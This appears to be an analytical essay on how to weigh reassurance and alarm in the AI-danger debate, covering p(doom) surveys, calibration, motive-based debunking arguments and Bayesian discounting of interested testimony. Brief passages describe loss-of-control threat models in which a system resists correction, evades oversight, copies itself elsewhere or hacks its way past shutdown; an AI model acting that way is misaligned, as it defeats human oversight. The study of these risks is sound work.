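# Telling calibrated reassurance from motivated reassurance in arguments about AI danger

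## The dispute and the terms it needs

In motivated reasoning, what a person wants or fears to be true influences what they conclude, often without their noticing. In the public dispute over whether artificial intelligence endangers humanity, each side accuses the other of it. Critics say that optimists believe what pays or comforts them, and that pessimists believe what makes them feel important, brings in grants or matches a fear they already had. When executives such as Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic warned of catastrophe in 2026, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said the people spreading such claims "must be doing it for ulterior reasons". Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, pointed out that Nvidia supplies chips to much of the industry.

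Both accusations could be correct without changing how dangerous AI is. But most people cannot check the technical arguments, so they judge the people making them, and they need some way to tell well-founded confidence from confidence that comes from hope or fear.

In this report, *reassurance* is the claim that the danger from AI is low or manageable, and *alarm* is the claim that the danger is high enough to require drastic caution. Either claim can be right, and a person can make either one for good or bad reasons.

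### What the danger is, and how far estimates differ

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes two main routes by which AI might lead to human extinction. The first is accident or misuse. For instance, AI could help a small group make a biological weapon that once required a state laboratory. The second is loss of control. The argument is that people find it hard to specify exactly what they want a system to do, so a powerful system may end up with a goal its makers did not intend. Whatever that goal is, staying switched on and gathering resources will probably help the system achieve it (this is called instrumental convergence). The system therefore has a reason to resist correction by its makers, and if its abilities exceed theirs, it will succeed. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as summarised in Inside Privacy's *International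 AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks and Safeguards*, links loss of control to abilities such as evading oversight and carrying out long-term plans, and notes that experts differ widely on how likely it is.

The worst outcomes are extinction and permanent disempowerment, in which humans survive but lose their say over the future for good. A person's *p(doom)* is their probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The term and most uses of it are informal. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) collects some current figures. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has said 99.99%. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, says 10% to 20%, and adds that anyone giving such a number is making a wild guess. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, calls doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. In surveys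 of the wider profession, estimates vary just as widely. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that among 1,321 AI researchers who answered in 2023, the middle 90% of estimates ran from 0% to 70%.

Some of this spread is real disagreement, and some of it comes from people answering different questions. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans "within the next decade" above 10%, which specifies both an outcome and a deadline. Amodei's 10% to 25% is for a "catastrophic outcome", which could be much milder. The expert panel in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gave a median estimate for the death of a tenth of humanity by 2100 of 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses fast. Swoboda and colleagues find writers on both sides using "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential"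 interchangeably.

The conditions a question asks people to assume matter as much as how its terms are defined. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people at a Harvard book event and told them to assume that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded". Someone might answer 40% with that assumption and 4% without it, because they expect governments to step in. That person would sound alarmed in one interview and reassuring in the next, even though their view hadn't changed and both answers were honest.

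AI researchers can seem to belong to either camp, depending on what they are asked. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked AI researchers an open question in the summer of 2024: what one thing about AI worries you most? Of the 3,718 replies, about 3% named existential risk, and about another 4% named the related worries of alignment and control. Yet in the 2023 survey by Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart, between 38% and 51% of researchers, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. These results are compatible, because a researcher can think a catastrophe has a one-in-ten chance and still worry most about disinformation, which is already happening. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking scientists for probabilities hides how uncertain and varied their views are, and their concern about false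 precision is reasonable. But a ranking of worries can't replace probabilities, because it doesn't show how likely researchers think the lower-ranked outcomes are.

### Calibration

A person is *calibrated* when their confidence matches how often their claims prove true. Suppose a forecaster makes ten claims about the coming year, such as that a bill will pass or a company will release a new model by June, and gives each an 80% chance. If she is calibrated, she should expect about eight to come true. If only five do, she looks overconfident. If all ten do, she may have been underconfident, which is also a failure of calibration.

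Ten claims are little evidence of whether a forecaster is calibrated. If the claims are independent, a perfectly calibrated forecaster who makes ten claims at 80% will see six or fewer come true about one time in eight, just by chance. A worse forecaster, whose "80%" claims really come true 60% of the time, will get eight or more right about one time in six. Telling the two apart takes dozens of claims at least. A forecaster can also be calibrated while knowing little. Someone who knows that it rains on three days in ten and says "30%" every morning is calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

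Calibration is a property of a set of claims, but human extinction can happen only once. If someone puts the chance of extinction from AI at 10% and humanity survives, that outcome doesn't show whether the estimate was a good one. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's remedy for vague experts was to make them state something measurable, fix a date and wait. Harford (2026) remarks in *The problem with P(doom)* that waiting is "not wholly satisfactory" when the prediction is everyone's death. Tetlock is now involved in a project that tries to get round this by having AI forecasters also predict smaller disasters, down to a thousand deaths or a billion pounds of damage, so that people will still be alive to check the forecasts. This approach assumes that skill at predicting smaller disasters carries over to predicting extinction, which nobody can test directly.

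In this dispute, "calibrated" is nearly always a judgement about a person's habits, drawn from their other claims, and not about their mood. Someone with a good record might put the chance of extinction this century at 2%, which most people would call reassurance. But with some eight billion people alive, 2% is an expected loss of about 160 million lives, so she can support a large safety budget and worry about the subject without contradicting herself. The mathematician Gowers (2026) does the same calculation in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* for a reduction of 0.1 percentage points in the risk, and gets over eight million lives saved in expectation. Someone equally careful who says 30% wants drastic measures, but he also thinks things will more likely than not turn out all right, so he might reasonably pay into a pension.

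People who say there is no reason at all to worry about AI, or no hope at all, are taking a position that is harder to justify than they may realise. Someone who says 99.99% is calibrated only if such claims turn out wrong about once in ten thousand times, and someone who says 0% is calibrated only if what they rule out never happens.

### Lying, self-deception and selection

"He would say that, wouldn't he" can mean at least three things about the person it is aimed at: he is lying, he is sincere but self-deceived, or he is sincere and unbiased but we are hearing from him only because of the view he holds. People switch between these charges within a single paragraph, although each needs its own evidence.

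To lie, a person must say something they don't believe. A chief scientist would be lying if she told a parliamentary committee that the risk from her company's models was negligible, a week after writing to the board that she put it at 15%. So would the head of a campaign group who told donors that extinction within five years was more likely than not, but told his brother the chance was about 1%. Private statements like these would settle the question, as would internal forecasts or conduct that makes no sense if the public claim is sincere. A salary doesn't show that someone is lying, because honest people draw salaries too. Nor does a changed estimate, because someone who said 2% in 2024 and 20% in 2026 may have responded to new evidence.

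Private memos can't expose self-deception, since self-deceived people write the same thing in private as in public. An engineer with a lot of unvested stock treats every safety failure as a bug that the next version will fix, and every good test result as proof that the method works. A researcher who gave up a career in physics to work on AI risk treats bad results as confirmation of the danger, and good results as a sign that the models have learned to hide it. Both believe what they say. Their bias may still show as a double standard when someone compares how they treated similar evidence for and against their view. It may also show when their beliefs change with their incentives although the evidence hasn't changed. One instance of either proves little, so a charge of bias needs a pattern of them.

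Gowers gives a real and unusually frank example. He writes that part of him had been "actively resisting" thinking about extinction risk, because he feared it would leave him with moral responsibilities he would rather avoid. He had put off reading a well-known book on the subject for the same kind of reason, as he had once put off Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* for fear of having to become a vegetarian. He was avoiding the evidence, rather than lying about it or weighing it with bias. His earlier lack of concern might still have been correct, but his account gives reason to doubt that he reached it by examining the evidence.

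Selection requires no fault in the speaker. A trade association sounds out ten equally careful computer scientists and sends the one with the lowest estimate to testify. A television producer calls twelve researchers and books the one who says 60%. Both speakers give views they reached honestly, but their audiences are misled about what careful people think. Sincere estimates range from 0% to 70%, so anyone who asks enough experts can find one who holds almost any figure in that range. Supporting a charge of selection requires evidence about who else was approached and what they thought. The speaker's emails and psychology don't help to establish it.

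Self-selection also affects the estimates on both sides. The Harvard audience gave a median of about 50% before the talk started, compared with 5% from the AI researchers in 2023. Kestin and Soares attribute the gap partly to who attends a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and partly to differences in wording and date. (Soares co-wrote the book and gave the talk.) They also point out that people who thought AI very dangerous may have chosen other careers, which would lower the estimates among AI researchers.

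The charges can be very hard to separate in practice. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), industry staff averaged 3.57 on the statement that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, while safety researchers averaged 1.57. Self-interest in either group could explain that gap. But the gap would also appear if nobody were biased and worried people went into safety work while unworried people went into industry, or if safety researchers knew more about the arguments. Field leans towards the explanation based on knowledge, because the least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with ideas such as instrumental convergence. But concern could as easily lead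 to familiarity, since people read up on what already worries them. The safety group was also small, about a tenth of the sample, and came mostly from a single fellowship. To separate the explanations, someone would have to follow the same people before and after they changed jobs.

### Choosing whom to believe

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a layperson should decide which of two rival experts is more credible, now known as the novice/expert problem. He lists five kinds of evidence a novice can use: how the experts argue against each other, how many other experts agree with each, what qualified judges think of them, their interests and biases, and their track records. Several of these are hard to use on AI danger. The experts disagree widely, the judges with the best credentials are parties to the dispute, and the central prediction cannot build up a track record. Interests and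 biases are still easy to look up. Anyone can find out who owns shares in what, or which foundation pays for which institute, and this probably explains why so much of the public argument is about interests and biases.

Others doubt that the novice can get very far. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) is sceptical that assessing the experts reliably leads a layperson to a better-justified belief, but grants that trying to settle the technical issue oneself is even less promising. The philosopher Alexander Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance*, considers cases where a listener has no good grounds for trusting any of the experts to be sincere, or where all of them may have interests at odds with the listener's. He suspects that this is the usual situation. It certainly describes someone watching a chip executive and a safety campaigner on the evening news.

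Asking a chatbot does not solve the problem. Kauk put the extinction question to 241 language models and got a median answer of 10%. Nine in ten of the models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the human researchers gave. But 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources, and Kauk concludes that the answers probably echo what people have already written. If so, they are not an independent opinion, and their narrow range hides the disagreement among the people they echo.

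Outsiders cannot just wait for the experts to settle the dispute, either. Voters and legislators have to decide now how tightly to regulate the companies. Trusting wishful reassurance risks a preventable disaster, while acting on unfounded alarm means forgoing medicines and growth. Outsiders also have motives of their own. When Gowers avoided the subject, he was deciding what to read as a member of the audience, not advising anyone about AI.

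## What an argument from motive can and cannot show

In 1941 the writer C. S. Lewis coined the word "Bulverism" for the habit of explaining how an opponent came to be wrong without first showing that he is wrong. He named it after an imaginary boy, Ezekiel Bulver. At the age of five, Bulver hears his father maintain that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and his mother reply, "Oh you say that because you are a man." Bulver concludes that he never needs to refute anybody, because he can assume that his opponent is mistaken and go straight to explaining the mistake.

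Lewis thought we should check whether a belief is wrong before asking what motive explains it. In his example, a man does his accounts and finds that he has a lot of money, and his friend suspects wishful thinking. The friend can find out whether the money is there by checking the sums, but not by studying the man's psychology. The wish makes no difference if the sums are right and may explain the error if they are wrong, but the friend has to check them to know which is the case.

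Bulverism is one form of the genetic fallacy, which is the mistake of accepting or rejecting a claim because of where it came from. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, discusses the suggestion that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease that is said to cause self-loathing. Even if the suggestion is right, anyone who wants to reject those views still has to find a fault in the reasons Marx gave. Likewise, anyone who offers Huang's remark about "ulterior reasons" as an answer to the warnings about AI still has to find a fault in the reasons given for those warnings.

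The origin of a belief can still matter, however. Kahane points out that if someone decides what to believe by flipping a coin, her belief is unjustified, and we can tell this without examining what the belief is about. Lewis's example also depends on the friend having the account books in front of him. Suppose the friend is instead a lender who has only the man's word that he can repay a loan. The man's habit of overestimating his wealth is then one of the most useful things the lender could know. Most people following the dispute over AI are in the lender's position, as they are on most other subjects. Ballantyne (2015) begins *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* by observing that most of our beliefs come from the word of others, and that we often reject what others tell us by attributing biases to them.

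The origin of a belief also matters when a person has no further reasons to give for it. Kahane thinks moral beliefs ultimately rest on intuitions that nobody can support with further argument. Numerical estimates of extinction risk are partly like this. A researcher who says 15% can usually give arguments for taking the danger seriously, but she can't derive the 15% from them, and someone who accepts the same arguments might say 5%. The last step is a judgement, and if something has distorted it, she has no separate calculation to rely on instead.

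### The steps of the argument

Kahane's main subject is the use of evolution to discredit moral beliefs, but he first sets out a general form that covers any attempt to discredit a belief by its cause. Philosophers call these debunking arguments. An argument from motive is the psychological kind, and it has two premises and a conclusion:

1. *Causal premise:* some process X explains why a person believes a claim.
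2. *Epistemic premise:* X is "off track", meaning that it does not track the truth.
3. *Conclusion:* the person's belief is unjustified.

Roughly, a process tracks the truth if it tends to produce a belief when that belief is true and not when it is false. Kahane leaves the notion intuitive and gives the example of a doting mother who believes that whatever her son does is admirable. She would believe this whether he did one thing or the opposite. Her affection is no more connected than a coin toss to whether he behaved well, even though it isn't random.

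The causal premise needs a strong sense of "explains", because every belief has some off-track causes. Kahane suggests that if Einstein had been a better musician, he might never have taken up physics or come to believe the theory of relativity. That is no reason to doubt relativity. The argument succeeds only if the off-track process explains the belief so fully that it leaves no room for a process that does track the truth.

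White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, begins with a case in which the cause of a belief supports it. He believes that his friend Tom has a baby boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen, which is usually a boy's name. That memory helps cause his belief and is also his grounds for it. Suppose he then learns that nobody told him the name and he dreamed it. The memory still causes him to believe that Tom has a son, but it is no longer a reason to believe it. Learning the cause of a belief should make us doubt the belief when we had been relying on that cause as evidence and it turns out to have no connection with the facts.

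"She only thinks AI is safe because she works there" is ambiguous. It could mean that she has shares in the company and hopes they will go up. It could also mean that she has spent three years looking at the company's test results, which outsiders haven't seen. Her job would cause her belief in both cases, but in the second it would be a reason to listen to her.

### What remains when the argument succeeds

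Suppose a thermometer reads 38 degrees and a father concludes that his daughter has a fever. If a second thermometer, which he knows to be accurate, then reads 36.8, he has a *rebutting defeater*, which is evidence that she has no fever. If he instead discovers that the first thermometer is stuck at 38, he has an *undercutting defeater* (Kahane calls it an undermining one). It takes away his grounds for believing that she has a fever, but it isn't evidence that she is well, so he has to go by whatever else he knows, such as how her forehead feels.

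Arguments from motive supply undercutting defeaters, which challenge the justification for a belief without showing that it is false. Kahane calls them "purely negative", because showing that a belief is unjustified does not justify the opposite belief. At most, it makes the opposite belief better supported by comparison.

People arguing about AI often miss that testimony is not evidence either way if the speaker would have given it regardless of the facts. Suppose a legislator puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% after reading the published evidence. A company scientist testifies that the danger is small, and she lowers her estimate to 4%. She later learns that the scientist would have said the same thing whatever the company's tests had found. Her estimate should go back to 10%. If she raises it to 20%, she is treating worthless reassurance as evidence of danger. Likewise, if a campaigner's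 speech moves her from 10% to 25% and she then learns that he would have given it in any circumstances, she should return to 10%, not drop to 2%.

She might object that the company paid for reassurance because it had something to hide, and she could be right. If she finds a test report that the company buried, she should raise her estimate of the danger, because the report itself is direct evidence about it. The report would count just as much if a company with no financial interest had lost it by accident.

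On some views of justification, a person can be justified in holding a belief whose cause doesn't track the truth, as long as she is unaware of that cause. Kahane argues that, on any plausible view, she can't keep holding the belief on the same grounds once she learns of it. So a speaker may be blameless even when an argument from motive gives her audience a reason to stop relying on her.

### The argument applied to an optimist and a pessimist

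Anna tests models at an AI company. She owns company shares worth several years' salary, and she believes that the danger from AI is manageable. A critic argues as follows:

1. Anna's financial stake explains why she believes that the danger is manageable.
2. A financial stake does not track the truth about the danger. Anna would own the same shares, and would have the same reason for hope, if the models were extremely dangerous.
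3. Anna's belief is therefore unjustified.

The epistemic premise is hard to dispute. The causal premise needs more evidence, because the critic has shown only that Anna owns shares. He also needs to show that the shares influenced her belief and that the test results she reads every week played no part in it. If those results would persuade a careful person who owned no shares, Anna's belief has support that tracks the truth. Her shares would then be like Einstein's musical ability, which helped determine what he worked on but not whether he was right.

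The critic might reply that Anna took the job for the money, decided that the work was safe so that she could feel comfortable about it, and only looked at the evidence afterwards. Kahane allows that a belief that starts badly can later acquire good reasons, and that the bad start no longer matters if those reasons now sustain it. He distinguishes this from rationalisation, in which the motive also selects and shapes the reasons. The two are very difficult to tell apart from outside, since Anna can give respectable reasons in either case. It would help to know what she did when a test went badly. If she would have held the same view whatever the tests showed, she is in the same position as the doting mother.

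Ben writes policy papers for a safety organisation whose donors give money because they fear AI. He believes that catastrophe is more likely than not. The argument against him runs:

1. Ben's dependence on his employer and colleagues explains why he believes that catastrophe is likely.
2. That dependence does not track the truth about the danger. His salary and his friendships would pull him towards alarm even if AI were quite safe.
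3. Ben's belief is therefore unjustified.

Suppose Ben already held this view at university and turned down better-paid work to join the organisation because of it. Then his job didn't produce the belief. The critic could instead claim that the job sustains it, because Ben would have to disappoint his friends and look for other work if he became less worried. This is plausible, but it is a different causal claim and needs its own evidence, such as how he responds when a safety technique works better than he predicted.

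Ben's defenders could also question the epistemic premise. If the donors follow the evidence carefully and would stop giving when the danger receded, his employer's funding does depend partly on how great the danger is. Anna's defenders could say something similar about her shares, which would presumably lose value if the company's models began causing disasters. I would not put much weight on either link in a real case, because many other things affect share prices and donations.

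Critics of either of them usually show only that a motive exists, and both premises require more than that. Kahane complains that people in parts of the humanities and social sciences often start with a surprising guess about where a view came from, treat the guess as established, and then declare the view discredited. He doesn't ask for certainty. It may be enough to show that the off-track explanation is significantly more plausible than the alternative, in which the person is responding to the truth. The critic doesn't have to identify the exact motive either, because Anna's belief would be no better justified if it came from pride in her work instead of from her shares. But listing her assets isn't enough, because the critic has to compare the two explanations.

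Debunking is often easier when the target is agreement within a group. Kahane cites the philosopher Tim Mulgan's point about the "experience machine", an imaginary device that gives its user any pleasant experience he likes. Philosophers widely take this thought experiment to refute the view that pleasure is all that matters. Many undergraduates find it unconvincing, but few of them go on to become philosophers, so the consensus among professionals is weaker evidence than it looks. Agreement among the staff of an AI company or a safety organisation is likewise weaker evidence if people who stop sharing the prevailing view tend to leave. But their leaving doesn't weaken the reasons that individual members can give for that view.

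### Explanations that fit either side

Kahane notes that both sides of a dispute can be open to debunking at once, as Anna and Ben are. Anyone who hopes to win the argument about AI by pointing to the other side's motives may therefore face the same argument about their own.

Sometimes people use a single motive to explain opposite statements. When a chief executive warns that his product could end the world, critics say that he is advertising how powerful it is. If he had called it safe, they could have said that he was protecting sales. Because this appeal to profit would fit either statement, it can't explain why he made one rather than the other, and his warning is no evidence that profit was the cause. A critic can make the explanation testable by using it to predict what the executive will do, for example that he will stop giving warnings as soon as a costly bill comes before the legislature.

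A more cynical critic might argue that the executive will say whatever serves his interests at the time. If so, his statements carry no information, and listeners should ignore both his reassurances and his warnings. They still have no reason to favour either view of the danger.

In other cases, people attribute a different motive to each side, saying that optimists want money and pessimists want to feel important. These explanations at least make different predictions about different people. But someone could use them almost unchanged in an argument about climate change or nuclear war, where the danger may be quite different. Because they contain nothing specific to AI, they can't show how dangerous it is.

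Kahane proposes that people who use such arguments to support their own view should, at a minimum, first rule out that the same influence, or a similar one, shaped what they believe. He illustrates the danger with Peter Singer, who has suggested that people think as they do about abortion and euthanasia because Christianity dominated their society for two thousand years. Nietzsche also thought this heritage had distorted Western morality, but he would have counted Singer's utilitarianism among the distortions. A campaigner who dismisses company scientists because they depend on their employers should likewise ask who pays him, and what would happen to his reputation if he announced he had been wrong.

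If the debunking succeeded completely against everyone, no side would win, because the public would have no trustworthy testimony left and would have to rely on evidence it could check for itself. Kahane describes a less drastic outcome for cases where an influence that does not track the truth only partly shapes a belief, and we can roughly gauge how much. We should then treat the belief as less justified in proportion to that influence, so some people's beliefs can lose more justification than others'.

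### Whether unequal motives break the symmetry

That possibility gives critics of one side a good reply. A bribe of £10 million is more likely to corrupt a judge than a bribe of £10, though both are bribes. Likewise, if optimists have much stronger motives than pessimists, or the reverse, their testimony isn't equally suspect just because both have motives. *bias defended*, a reply to critics in a philosophy journal, supports the underlying principle, holding that an unbiased believer is generally better placed than a biased one to resist the sceptical pressure from disagreement.

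Some history suggests that industry has the stronger motive. Swoboda and colleagues observe that technology executives have typically minimised risks in policy discussions, and compare this with the tobacco and energy industries. This is a reasonable ground for extra caution about reassurance from executives, but it is weaker than it first appears. People remember tobacco because its executives were wrong, and a fair comparison would also include companies that gave accurate reassurance about harmless products, which don't become famous for it. The pattern also tells us little about an academic optimist with no shares, and it makes executives who warn about their own products harder to explain.

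Financial stakes are also a poor measure of how strongly a motive influences belief. In *Debunking Creedal Beliefs*, Joshi raises a sceptical challenge to beliefs that other people scrutinise but that have almost no consequences for the individual if they are wrong. Political beliefs are the standard case. One voter's mistake hardly ever changes an election, but her friends may notice at once if she changes sides. Joshi draws on research in which partisans reason lazily or with bias when it suits them, and political knowledge seems to make this worse.

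A commentator's private estimate of AI risk has almost no effect on whether a catastrophe happens, but his readers and colleagues care a great deal about which side he is on. The same is true of a modestly paid campaigner and of a volunteer programmer who thinks that talk of extinction is nonsense. Neither has millions at stake, yet both could be more biased than an engineer who does. The engineer may even have some reason to be accurate about ordinary product failures, since one could wipe out her savings. She has no such extra reason to be accurate about extinction, which would harm her no more than everyone else.

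Anyone who claims that one side is more biased needs evidence of bias beyond the disagreement itself. A pessimist who infers that optimists are biased because they fail to see an obvious danger has assumed that the danger is obvious, which the optimists dispute. An optimist who treats alarm as a symptom of anxiety makes the same mistake. Lewis's complaint applies to both, even when the accuser sincerely believes that he is the unbiased one.

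Better evidence could come from a survey that follows people as they change jobs. Suppose it found that those who joined AI companies lowered their estimates of the probability of catastrophe by eight percentage points on average, while those who joined safety organisations raised theirs by two. That would suggest that AI companies influence their staff's estimates more than safety organisations do, provided the researchers could rule out that company staff had simply learned more. Listeners could then justifiably discount the opinions of company staff more heavily, but even a large difference wouldn't be a reason to think that their arguments fail.

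### Judging an argument without judging its author

When someone has published an argument in full, readers can often check the sums, as Lewis recommended. Swoboda and colleagues do this for three popular arguments against focusing on existential risk from AI, turning each into numbered premises. They say it matters little who makes the arguments. One of the researchers works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. A critic could easily give him the same treatment as Ben, but a reader who has the premises and the replies can evaluate them without knowing where he works.

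The *distraction argument* holds that talk of existential risk draws attention away from harms that AI is causing now, such as misinformation and biased decisions. In the press, it often comes with the accusation that companies like talking about distant dangers because it spares them scrutiny today. Swoboda and colleagues replace this accusation about motive with checkable claims about effects, namely that the discourse increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy discussions, and leads companies and politicians to concentrate on the future.

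They find little support for most of the distraction argument. Investment in generative AI did rise almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the money and the worry. California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk, the opposite of what one would expect if the argument were right. They concede that some distraction is possible. Their conclusion seems fair on the evidence they give, although a few laws can't show what legislators would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. In any case, the argument is about where attention should go, so the danger could be real even if talk of extinction is a serious distraction.

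The *argument from human frailty* comes closer to reassurance. Its premise is that AI can threaten humanity's existence only through human failings such as recklessness or poor foresight. Reducing those failings would therefore reduce the danger, and since we already have good reasons to reduce them, we would have little need to spend much on studying scenarios in which AI takes over. Swoboda and colleagues object to the last step because we may need to study those scenarios to find out which failings matter most. They also doubt that a failing is always necessary, since several research groups might each act sensibly and still create a danger when someone combines their results. A defender could call the careless combination a human failing too, but if every technological accident counts as one, the premise no longer helps us decide what to fix.

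According to the *checkpoints argument*, humanity will have several chances to stop a dangerous system: it can decline to build one, keep control of the resources the system needs, keep it away from weapons, or switch it off. The psychologist Steven Pinker's version is simply "don't build one." Swoboda and colleagues reply that the later checkpoints would probably fail. By definition, a superintelligence greatly exceeds human abilities in nearly every domain, including planning and persuasion, so it could copy itself elsewhere or hack its way to what it needs. They take the first checkpoint more seriously, but they doubt that developers would recognise when to stop or agree to do so. No leading lab joined the pause proposed in the 2023 letter.

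This is the most disputable of their three replies, and a reader can see why without knowing anything about the people who wrote it. The reply relies largely on defining the system as having overwhelming abilities and then inferring that people could not contain it, but people may meet weaker systems first. If one of those misbehaves and its operators shut it down, governments might become much more willing to cooperate than they were in 2023. The reply would be stronger with an argument that such a warning is unlikely, or that governments would ignore it.

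Motives still have some bearing on a published argument. They give readers a reason to look for what an author left out. Swoboda and colleagues say that they chose the arguments they believed to be most popular and that others exist, so a reader who finds all three replies convincing has not yet seen the best case for reassurance. Motives also matter where a premise rests on the author's judgement. Readers can look up which bills a governor signed, but not whether a superintelligence would be able to hide copies of itself, and a reader with no technical training who accepts that premise is partly taking the authors' word for it.

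## How far a motive should discount a speaker's word

Readers who can't check a premise have to take someone's word for it, and a motive can make that word less reliable without making it worthless. Arithmetic can help readers estimate how much less reliable. They can treat the statement "AI is safe" as evidence, like a test result, and compare how likely the speaker would be to say it if AI is safe with how likely he would be to say it if AI is dangerous.

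### The calculation

Suppose a legislator puts the chance of serious danger at 10%, so that in her view the odds are 9 to 1 in favour of safety. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability, has a simple form for odds:

*new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio*

The likelihood ratio of "it is safe" is the probability that the speaker says so if AI is safe, divided by the probability that he says so if AI is dangerous. The probabilities in this example are invented.

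A disinterested expert would say "safe" 80% of the time if AI is safe and, because she makes mistakes, 20% of the time if it is dangerous. Her ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 4, so when she says "safe", the odds that AI is safe rise from 9:1 to 36:1. The legislator's estimate of the chance that it is dangerous falls from 10% to about 2.7%.

Now suppose the speaker is a company spokesman whose job is to reassure people. He would say "safe" 95% of the time if AI is safe and 85% of the time if it is dangerous. His ratio is only about 1.12, so the estimate falls from 10% to about 9%. If he would say "safe" whatever the facts, his ratio is 1 and the estimate stays at 10%.

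The legislator's 10% estimate of the danger does not rise when the spokesman says "safe." It would rise only if the spokesman were more likely to say this when AI is dangerous than when it is safe. That would be true if the company hired spokesmen only after bad test results, but the legislator would need evidence that it does. The spokesman's salary alone is only an undercutting defeater, meaning that it weakens his word as evidence of safety but is not evidence of danger.

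The spokesman's two percentages could come from the way he reports test results. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probability in forensics, covers evidence that reaches a court only through a witness. It defines a "lie factor" as the chance that the witness reports the evidence when it is false, divided by the chance that he reports it when it is true. Suppose the disinterested expert passes on a company's test results unchanged, and the tests come out clean 80% of the time if AI is safe and 20% if it is dangerous. The spokesman sees the same results, but says "safe" after 98% of clean tests and 82% of failed ones. His lie factor is about 0.84, and his overall rates are about 95% and 85%. If he said "safe" after every clean test and only half of the failed ones, his word would lower the estimate to about 7%. A speaker can therefore mislead people fairly often and still be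 worth listening to. The calculation is the same whether he is lying or has convinced himself that the failed tests don't matter.

A spokesman usually gives reasons as well as a conclusion. In *The Bottom Line*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines box owners bidding to hire a clever arguer, who will try to convince buyers that the highest bidder's box contains a diamond. The arguer picks his conclusion before looking for reasons, so the conclusion is evidence only of which owner paid more. In *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, dkl9 (2023) replies that a convincing case is usually harder to make for a false claim than for a true one, so a convincing case from a hired arguer is still some evidence. These views are compatible, because the arguer's case can be evidence for the claim even if the bare conclusion is not.

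Listeners should also become less confident in a claim when a capable advocate makes a weaker case for it than he probably could have if it were true, as readers argue in the discussion under *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, another essay by Yudkowsky. So the spokesman could raise the legislator's estimate above 10% after all, by defending his company weakly when she had expected a strong defence.

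### Rewards for alarm, and testimony against interest

The same arithmetic applies to a campaigner whose donors reward alarm. Suppose he would say "dangerous" 95% of the time if AI is dangerous and 85% of the time if it is safe. His warning raises the legislator's estimate from 10% to about 11%. If he would be equally likely to give the warning in either case, the estimate stays at 10%, and his motive is no reason to lower it. A warning from the disinterested expert, who would say "dangerous" 80% of the time if AI is dangerous and 20% of the time if it is safe, would raise the estimate to about 31%.

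A chip seller does better when customers and governments think AI is safe, so warning about its dangers goes against his interests. Suppose he would issue a warning 15% of the time if AI is dangerous and 5% of the time if it is safe. A warning is unlikely either way, but it is three times as likely if AI is dangerous. If he issues one, a 10% estimate of danger rises to 25%, because the odds go from 1:9 to 3:9.

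The chip seller's percentages are the spokesman's subtracted from 100%. Someone who says "safe" 95% of the time if AI is safe and 85% of the time if it is dangerous will warn of danger 5% and 15% of the time. The same incentive makes his reassurance nearly worthless and his warnings informative. Before he speaks, the legislator should expect a 94% chance of reassurance, which would lower her estimate of the danger to 9%, and a 6% chance of a warning, which would raise it to 25%. Weighted by their chances, these average out at the 10% she started with, so knowing his incentive gives her no reason to change her estimate before he speaks.

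| Speaker and statement | Probability if AI is dangerous | Probability if AI is safe | Estimate of danger, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested expert: "safe" | 0.20 | 0.80 | 2.7% |
| Spokesman: "safe" | 0.85 | 0.95 | 9% |
| Anyone who would say it regardless | 1 | 1 | 10% |
| Campaigner: "dangerous" | 0.95 | 0.85 | 11% |
| Disinterested expert: "dangerous" | 0.80 | 0.20 | 31% |
| Chip seller: "dangerous" | 0.15 | 0.05 | 25% |
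| Campaigner: "safe" | 0.05 | 0.15 | 3.6% |

*All probabilities are illustrations.*

With these numbers, the chip seller's warning still carries less weight than the disinterested expert's. A statement against the speaker's interest is surprising, but its weight depends on how much more likely he is to make it if it is true than if it is false. If the chip seller enjoyed shocking people and would warn 5% of the time whatever the facts, his warning would be just as rare, but the legislator would learn nothing from it. She could also be wrong about his interests. If warnings made his chips sound more powerful, or led to rules that hurt his rivals, he might readily give them even when AI was safe. Real warnings from executives, such as those of 2026, are evidence of this kind only to the extent that they went against the executives' interests.

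### Some measured rates

Nobody has measured these probabilities for AI, but in medicine researchers have studied how often people with a financial stake reach convenient conclusions. Goldman cites a comparison of reports on new cancer drugs in which 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. *Association Between Conflicts of Interest and Authors' Positions on Harms of Varenicline* examined opinion pieces about a stop-smoking drug. Among pieces with industry funding or authors with conflicts of interest, 84% were positive about the drug's role, compared with 39% of the others.

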